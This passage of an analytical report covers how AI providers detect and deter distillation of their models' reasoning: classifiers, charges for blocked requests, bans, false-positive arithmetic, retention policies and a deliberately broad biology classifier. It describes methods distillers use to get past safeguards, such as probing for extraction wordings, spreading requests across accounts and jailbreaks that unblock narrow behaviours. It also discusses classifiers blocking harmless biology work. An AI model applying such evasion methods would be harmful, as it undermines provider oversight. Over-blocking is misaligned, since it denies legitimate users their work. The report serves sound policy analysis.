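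Anthropic first applied the check only to API accounts created on or after August 31, 2026, where it saw most of the abuse. Older accounts remain exempt on Fable 5.1 and on the Opus, Sonnet and Haiku 5.5 models. The exemption spares established customers but probably also makes old accounts more valuable to resellers. The check covers every API account on Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2.

Anthropic closed two other routes to the reasoning. According to 许, older models can't read the reasoning of newer ones, so a distiller can't take a block of reasoning from a well-protected model to one with weaker safeguards. On several recent models, only the account that created a block, or one linked to it, can use it, so a distiller whose account is banned can't use its stored blocks on the next one. This restriction also protects honest users, because a leaked transcript no longer exposes private information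 in the reasoning.

OpenAI has built something similar. O'Shei reports that if a user edits an earlier message, OpenAI's API drops the reasoning that followed it. OpenAI also runs classifiers on the text that its models send to other software, such as a search tool, because that text could leak reasoning.

### Making repeated attempts expensive

Some attempts simply ask the model to reveal its reasoning, which no check on earlier messages can stop. Anthropic uses a two-stage classifier to detect such requests and reports a false-positive rate below 0.1%. OpenAI also trained its models to resist such requests.

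O’Shei reports that in an internal OpenAI test, attempts to extract reasoning from earlier requests succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra. DoNews's *OpenAI发布对抗性蒸馏防御措施* (2026), an automatically generated Chinese news item, gives the same figures and adds that the success rate for extracting the reasoning behind the current request fell from 22.9% to 0.9%. The tests used six attacking models.

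A distiller needs about two attempts for each piece of reasoning at a 54.0% success rate and about 500 at 0.2%, if every attempt is equally likely to succeed. But a 0.2% average could also mean that one wording in 500 works every time, and a distiller would need to find it only once. The laboratory that tested thousands of extraction requests on Claude was apparently searching for such wordings.

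A provider can limit how often a suspected distiller tries to get past its safeguards, and charge for the attempts that fail. Anthropic sets stricter usage limits for accounts that keep trying to extract reasoning, 许 reports. Since September 24 it has also charged for requests blocked by any safeguard with a false-positive rate below 0.1%. A distiller that needed 500 attempts to get one answer used to pay only for the one that worked, but now pays for all 500. Customers whose requests are blocked by mistake also pay.

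### Answers that teach less

Final answers are harder to protect than reasoning, because customers need them. In February, Anthropic said it was developing safeguards that would make Claude's outputs less useful for illicit distillation without making the service worse for legitimate customers. Those aims conflict, because a mathematician who asks for a proof and a distiller who collects proofs want the same steps, and leaving some out harms both.

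A subtler option is to keep all the steps but change their wording. In antidistillation sampling, the provider adjusts the teacher's choice of tokens so that a student trained on the text does worse. Ideally, a person reading a single answer would notice nothing.

In practice the technique also makes the teacher worse. When Javaheri and colleagues tested it on a small model, the mildest setting reduced the teacher's performance on the relevant problems by 10%, the middle setting by 30% and the strongest by 86%. They consider even 10% too much for a commercial product, and they are surely right, because customers would switch to a competitor whose model made fewer mistakes. A provider could alter only the answers it gives to suspected distillers, but it would then silently give worse answers to any honest customer it had wrongly flagged, as in the June dispute.

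### Bans and identity checks

Banning an account stops all its activity. It also reveals less about the classifier than a refusal does, because the operator can't easily tell which request or payment detail led to the ban. 许 reports that Anthropic has banned tens of thousands of accounts for distillation, some less than two hours after their attack began. DoNews reports that OpenAI bans thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week.

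These large numbers also show how easily distillers get new accounts. In February, Anthropic said the resellers' networks had no single point of failure, because a new account replaces each one the company bans.

Acting quickly still makes a difference. At its peak, the Alibaba campaign averaged up to about 850 exchanges a day per account. At that rate, an account that lasted two hours would complete about 70. To keep up nearly 3 million exchanges a day, the operators would need around 42,000 new accounts every day, instead of the 3,500 they had. They could use each account more heavily, but that would make the accounts easier to spot. Javaheri and colleagues judged in September that providers probably recognised campaigns only in hindsight, which is no longer quite true if Anthropic can often act within two hours.

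Identity checks are meant to make it harder for banned users to open new accounts. Anthropic tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, which it said were the routes people most commonly exploited to set up fraudulent accounts. The checks also burden legitimate customers in these groups, who have little money or time for paperwork, and they don't stop a real customer from reselling access or selling transcripts.

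### What the October figures measure

The fall of around 90 to 99% that Anthropic announced in October was in "the number of reasoning tokens extracted by distillers", according to a Reuters report in Deccan Chronicle, *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026). A distiller that collects only final answers, or uses Claude to grade another model's work, might hardly affect that figure.

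Anthropic can also count only the extraction it detects. If a campaign moved to accounts the company hadn't recognised, the measured total would fall while the collecting continued. Anthropic calls its evidence early, and distillers had had only weeks to adapt to the newest measures when it published. A large fall is plausible because the checks on thinking blocks closed a route that distillers commonly used, but it is much less certain that the fall will last.

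### Why less data need not mean a weaker student

Even if the 99% figure is correct, the student won't be 99% weaker, because a model usually learns more from the first examples of a skill than from later ones. Suppose a student gains 5 points on some test for every tenfold increase in its training data. With 10 million examples it gains 35 points, and with 100,000 it gains 25. So losing 99% of the data would reduce its improvement by less than a third. In Khilar's small experiment the effect was more extreme, since the later problems added nothing for a student that already had some mathematical ability.

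A distiller that gets fewer outputs can save them for problems that its own model gets wrong and write the easy examples itself. It also keeps whatever it collected before the provider added defences, which could be a lot for the laboratories that Anthropic named in September.

Further training can also make up part of the loss. Javaheri and colleagues found that some defences that weaken a student immediately after distillation make little difference once its makers train it further. AI companies usually follow imitation with reinforcement learning, so a provider that tests its defence on a student straight after distillation may be measuring a disadvantage that will soon disappear.

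OpenAI found the opposite in its cybersecurity experiment. According to O'Shei, students trained on exact traces still outperformed those trained on summaries after a light round of reinforcement learning. Javaheri and colleagues tested only mathematics, and the students they trained further had at most 3 billion parameters, far fewer than a frontier model. The advantage of exact traces may last longer in security work, or it might have faded with more reinforcement learning. Neither experiment used nearly as much training as a large laboratory would, so it is hard to know which result is the better guide.

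Distillation is also only one source of a rival's progress. In testimony to the US Senate Judiciary Committee, Toner (2026) found strong evidence that Chinese companies distil American models to advance their own research, but called distillation far from the only factor. If a model's ability comes mostly from a laboratory's own engineers and computing power, cutting off access to Claude's reasoning can affect only the rest.

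Distillers can also switch to a less protected model, so Anthropic published its methods partly to persuade other developers and platforms to adopt them. Z.ai had already divided its work on GLM-5.3 between two American companies' models, so it could have kept distilling from one if it had lost access to the other. Providers that block distillers also give up revenue that providers that do nothing keep. Anthropic says its defences have cost it meaningful revenue because it turned away paying traffic that amounted to trillions of tokens, 许 reports.

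## Who is wrongly caught, and what does monitoring cost them?

On November 24, 2026, an anonymous user of the programming forum Hacker News asked how a company could prove that it wasn't distilling Claude. According to the post, Anthropic had accused the user's firm of collecting Claude's answers to train a model and had given it 24 hours to show otherwise, although the firm trained no models. Cornelißen (2026), in *Destillationsvorwurf gegen einen API-Kunden*, points out that there is no evidence for the story. The user didn't publish Anthropic's message or answer any replies, and Anthropic hadn't commented publicly two days later.

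The story is at least plausible, because the user named a likely cause. The firm ran an automated set of test questions whenever it changed its AI settings, to check whether anything had broken. Cornelißen reads Anthropic's terms as allowing this. But the provider would see a program sending many similar requests, as it would if someone were distilling its model.

Other users suspected that someone had stolen the firm's API key, the code that lets a customer's software use Claude. Customers often leave keys in public code or app packages by accident, and whatever a thief does with a key looks like the customer's own activity. If the key was stolen, Anthropic's classifier would have flagged the requests correctly, but the innocent firm would still have been responsible for them, because the contract makes customers responsible for all activity under their accounts.

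### Who looks like a distiller

| Honest user | Typical work | Signal it triggers |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarker | Gives every new model the same problems | Repeated prompts on a few subjects |
| Maker of synthetic data | Has a model invent 50,000 customer letters to test software | High volume from one template |
| User of a model as a grader | Has a model mark answers and explain the marks | Marking schemes and requests for reasoning |
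| Reseller | Passes on requests from many customers | Many users behind one account or payment card |
| Literature reviewer | Uploads papers on a virus and asks for a summary | A hazardous subject in the documents |
| Biology teacher | Asks how toxins affect nerves | A hazardous subject in the request |

The first three do things that the Frontier Model Forum lists among distillers' methods. The last two resemble people who condense dangerous material, so they are more likely to trigger a biology classifier than a distillation classifier.

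People who make synthetic data can break a provider's rules without realising it. Cornelißen notes that Anthropic's usage policy forbids training any AI model on Claude's answers without permission. A shop can use customer letters written by Claude to test its complaints form, but it needs permission to train a small spam filter on them. A provider that flagged the shop for doing so without permission would be enforcing its terms correctly, even though hardly anybody would call the spam filter dangerous.

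People who use a model as a grader often ask it to fill in a "reasoning" field before it gives a mark. Anthropic lists such fields among the common causes of a "reasoning_extraction" refusal. The developer may have copied a prompt template containing one months ago and forgotten about it. One participant in the Hacker News discussion reported that an AI agent had triggered the "reasoning_extraction" label while working on tax forms.

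Researchers reviewing literature have less control over what triggers a classifier. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, the checks cover everything the model reads, including files, search results and its memory of earlier conversations. A single paragraph in one of twenty papers could therefore block a request to summarize them.

This might also explain some of the stranger complaints. The Executive Brief's *Claude Fable 5 blocks “Hello” in under 5% of sessions, Anthropic admits* says that customers and researchers reported fallbacks on their first message. One was Mike Famulare, a principal research scientist at the Institute for Disease Modeling. A disease modeller's project files contain a lot of material about epidemics, so even a greeting may reach the classifier along with a lot of suspicious-looking text.

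### How many flags are correct

Suppose a provider receives 100 million requests, and 1 in 10,000 comes from a distiller, or 10,000 in total. If its classifier catches 90% of these, it correctly flags 9,000. If it also wrongly flags 0.1% of the other 99.99 million, that adds about 100,000 false positives. Only about 8% of the flags are then correct.

Anthropic reports a false-positive rate below 0.1% for its classifier against reasoning extraction. The real rate could be much lower, and distillers could account for more than one in 10,000 requests. Either would change the result a great deal.

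| Requests from distillers | Honest requests wrongly flagged | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.1% | 9,000 | 100,000 | 8% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% | 9,000 | 10,000 | 47% |
| 1 in 100 | 0.1% | 900,000 | 99,000 | 90% |

So outsiders can't tell from a rate below 0.1% how often a flag is right. They would also need to know how much of Anthropic's traffic comes from distillers, which even Anthropic can only estimate.

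The average also doesn't show who the mistakes affect. If all 100,000 wrong flags fell on the 1% of honest requests that most resemble distillation, the classifier would block one in ten of those requests and none of the others.

Anthropic's launch post for Fable 5 gives a figure that sounds much worse, with fallbacks in up to 5% of sessions. That figure covers all the classifiers, includes requests they were right to flag, and dates from four months earlier. It also counts sessions rather than requests, and a session contains many requests. With an error rate of 0.1% per request, a session of 50 requests has about a 5% chance of at least one wrong flag.

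### Judging accounts instead of requests

Suppose the 100 million requests come from 100,000 accounts that send 1,000 each, and ten of the accounts belong to distillers. The provider now acts only when an account has at least ten flags. An honest account gets one wrong flag on average. If the errors are random, its chance of getting ten or more is about 1 in 9 million. A distiller's account gets about 900 flags, so the provider would catch all ten distillers and almost certainly nobody else.

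Errors are rarely random, because a benchmark that triggers the classifier once will probably trigger it every time. Suppose half of the wrong flags go to 100 accounts that run benchmarks, about 500 to each. All 100 would exceed the threshold along with the ten distillers, so only 9% of the flagged accounts would belong to distillers, hardly better than the 8% for single requests.

Even so, the provider is in a better position because it has 110 accounts to investigate instead of 109,000 requests. A few people could do that in a week by reading some of the requests and asking each customer what the work is for. An honest firm can answer quickly if it keeps records of what each program sends and uses separate keys for testing and for its product, which is roughly what Cornelißen advises. A firm without such records would struggle to answer within 24 hours.

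Judging each account separately fails if the distillers spread their 10,000 requests over 5,000 accounts, because no account would reach ten flags. The provider then has to judge whole campaigns, and may link the wrong accounts. Khilar found that a customer who benchmarks from ten accounts can look just like a campaign. Mistakes about campaigns should be rarer than those about single requests, but each one does more damage. A university that loses all its accounts has to stop work, whereas a pupil whose algebra problem triggers a classifier can ask again.

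### Blocking harmless requests on purpose

Anthropic deliberately flags some requests that are probably harmless, as a safety margin. The bookbinding school could add such a margin by having its chatbot refuse every question about sewing. This would stop people from learning the secret binding from the chatbot, but it would also stop them from getting help with mending a paperback.

How wide the margin should be depends on the cost of each kind of mistake. Let *p* be the probability that a request is harmful, *M* the cost of answering a harmful request, and *B* the cost of blocking a harmless one. Blocking is the better choice when

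p × M > (1 − p) × B

or, rearranged, when *p* is greater than B / (B + M). If answering a harmful request is 10,000 times as bad as blocking a harmless one, the provider should block anything with more than about a 1 in 10,000 chance of being harmful. At that threshold, it blocks almost 10,000 harmless requests for each harmful one. Fallback makes *B* smaller and so justifies an even wider margin.

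This reasoning supports a wide margin for biological weapons, where one answer could conceivably matter a great deal, but not for model distillation. If a million algebra answers together do some harm, a single answer does about a millionth of it, so the provider can let quite a few through while it collects evidence about the account.

A wide margin also helps against jailbreaks. Anthropic explains that many jailbreaks unblock only one narrow behaviour. Someone who gets slightly past the classifier reaches only requests that were probably harmless to begin with.

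### The biology classifier

Anthropic launched Fable 5 with the margin so wide that it covered almost all of biology. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (August 2026) says the company knew this would frustrate legitimate users. Anthropic thought it would be worse to withhold the model from everyone for weeks or months while researchers refined the classifier, since most people don't use Fable for biology.

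A biology classifier is hard to narrow because the same knowledge can be used to help people or harm them. Scientists have to grow a pathogen to make a live vaccine against it. To develop captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, they isolated the components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. A request about those components could come from someone researching drugs or someone planning to poison a person.

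Over the summer, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's constitution, the written list of allowed and forbidden content, to describe benign uses in much more detail. It asked experts inside and outside the company for comments, produced new training data and retrained the classifier. In its tests, the new version reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85%. People who ask about symptoms or lab results, and teachers who ask about ordinary biology, should benefit most.

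Anthropic says it achieved this reduction by teaching the classifier finer distinctions, and that it checked the classifier "would still generally trigger" for harmful and dual-use research. Raising the threshold could have achieved the same reduction, but the classifier would have missed more dangerous requests. Anthropic didn't publish how many dangerous requests the old and new versions missed, so outsiders can't tell how much safety was lost, if any.

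Professional biologists gained much less. The classifier still blocks virology, toxicology and molecular design, and Anthropic's help page advises against using Fable for professional biology research or drug development. Most of those blocks may not count as errors, because Anthropic describes false positives as flags on content outside the classifier's scope, and it deliberately keeps dual-use biology in scope. The classifier therefore works correctly when it stops an honest vaccine researcher, and a very low false-positive rate would not mean that such researchers are rarely blocked.

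### Paying for a blocked request

To discourage repeated attacks, Anthropic has charged for some blocked requests since September 24. According to its developer documentation, when its classifiers stop a request before the model has written anything, the customer pays if the block is labelled "bio", "frontier_llm" or "reasoning_extraction", but not if it is labelled "cyber" or "general_harms".

The help page for Fable gives the same list of charges but calls the third category "distillation", which suggests that the "reasoning_extraction" label refers to the distillation classifier. The page also shows that these requests are now treated more harshly. In June, a request flagged as distillation fell back to Opus 4.8. Attempts to extract reasoning now get no answer from any model, so a developer with a clumsy template is billed without getting an answer until somebody finds the line that triggers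 the flag.

A blocked request usually costs little. At Fable 5's launch price of $10 per million input tokens, a blocked request of 1,000 tokens costs one cent. A distiller who needs 500 such attempts to get one piece of reasoning pays $5 for it, or $5 million for a million pieces. The charge rises with the length of the request, so a reviewer who uploads 200,000 tokens of virology papers pays $2 for a single block, and then pays for the answer from the fallback model.

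Anthropic reduces this burden a little for developers who use its automatic fallback. Once a conversation has fallen back to the other model, later requests in it normally go straight to that model for about an hour, so developers don't face the same block at every turn.

In a post titled *Issue* on Google's developer forum, a customer similarly complains that the company charges for requests Gemini 3.1 Pro rejects on safety grounds, including the tokens of a hidden safety prompt, whereas requests blocked by the previous version were free. It would probably be fairest to charge for blocked requests only when an account repeatedly triggers a classifier, since a single block reveals little about who sent the request.

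### Keeping everybody's traffic

The records that let a provider connect requests cover honest customers too. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it began keeping all traffic on its strongest models for 30 days, including traffic that reached them through other companies' cloud platforms. It said the data would help it catch attacks spread over many requests, and also help it find and reduce false positives. It promised to log each time an employee viewed the data, to delete it after 30 days in almost all cases, and not to train models on it.

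Little changed for people with a personal subscription, since Anthropic already kept their conversations for a time. But many businesses had negotiated contracts under which Anthropic kept nothing. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* warned that the new rule overrode those agreements for the models it covered, with no way to opt out. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reports that Microsoft restricted its internal use of the models, and that banks, law firms and healthcare providers couldn't adopt them because storing the data would violate privacy rules such as the European Union's GDPR. The GDPR lets companies store personal data if they have a lawful reason, so that claim is too sweeping, though a law firm may have promised its clients more privacy than the law requires.

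Benchmarkers objected for a different reason. The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests AI models on puzzles it keeps secret, declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because the retention rule would have exposed its private questions. As a result, the public also lost an independent measurement of the model.

OpenAI used the dispute to offer an alternative, Private Safety Processing, which it began testing in August. The system looks for misuse across related interactions without OpenAI retaining the customer's data. According to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), it sends the company only a narrowly defined safety signal. This protects privacy better, but it may make mistakes harder to correct. If the signal wrongly suggests distillation and nobody at OpenAI can read the requests behind it, the customer would have to supply evidence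 that it was wrong.

Anthropic changed course less than three months after the launch. Its Enterprise Frontier Safeguards keep the data in cloud storage that the customer controls, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1 launch addresses price and data retention concerns*. The same article called the original policy an unforced error. The reversal was less complete than CX Today's headline implies. Fable 5.1 requires 30-day retention unless Anthropic has expressly authorised an exception, according to Anthropic's *Turn on data retention for a Workspace in a zero data retention organization*. Customers without an exception can turn retention on for one workspace, a separate area within their account. A law firm could use Fable for marketing in that workspace and keep client files in another with an older model.

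Deleting requests after thirty days also makes slow campaigns harder to detect. By Khilar's formula, a moderately well-disguised campaign takes about nine weeks to detect, so Anthropic would have deleted the first month's requests before the evidence was strong enough. It could keep each week's suspicion scores after deleting the text, but reviewers couldn't check old scores against the requests. Keeping the text longer would help, but it would strengthen the privacy objection.

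### Identity checks and research

A provider that knows who its customers are can relax its safeguards for some of them. Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program, for instance, gives professionals access to Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with looser restrictions on biology. This is a sensible remedy for the vaccine researcher, who would otherwise have to use the fallback model. It will probably help large institutes more than a doctoral student or a scientist between jobs, who may find it harder to prove that their work is legitimate.

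The lack of identity checks can also hurt honest users. On June 12, 2026, the US government placed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 that barred foreign nationals from using them. Anthropic had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Fable 5 became available again on July 1, after the government lifted the controls.

Researchers who study AI face a further problem, because testing models is the work that looks most like distillation. Some of them had already lost trust in Fable 5 during the dispute over silent safeguards. Now they also have to follow the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee has unanimously approved. The bill would use export controls and sanctions against foreign actors who systematically copy American models. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, accepts that industrial-scale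 extraction calls for a strong legal response but warns that a badly calibrated law could criminalise ordinary academic benchmarking. The bill's focus on foreign actors should protect most American academics, but whether it would cover a foreign university that sends 50,000 test questions to an American model depends on how Congress defines "systematically".
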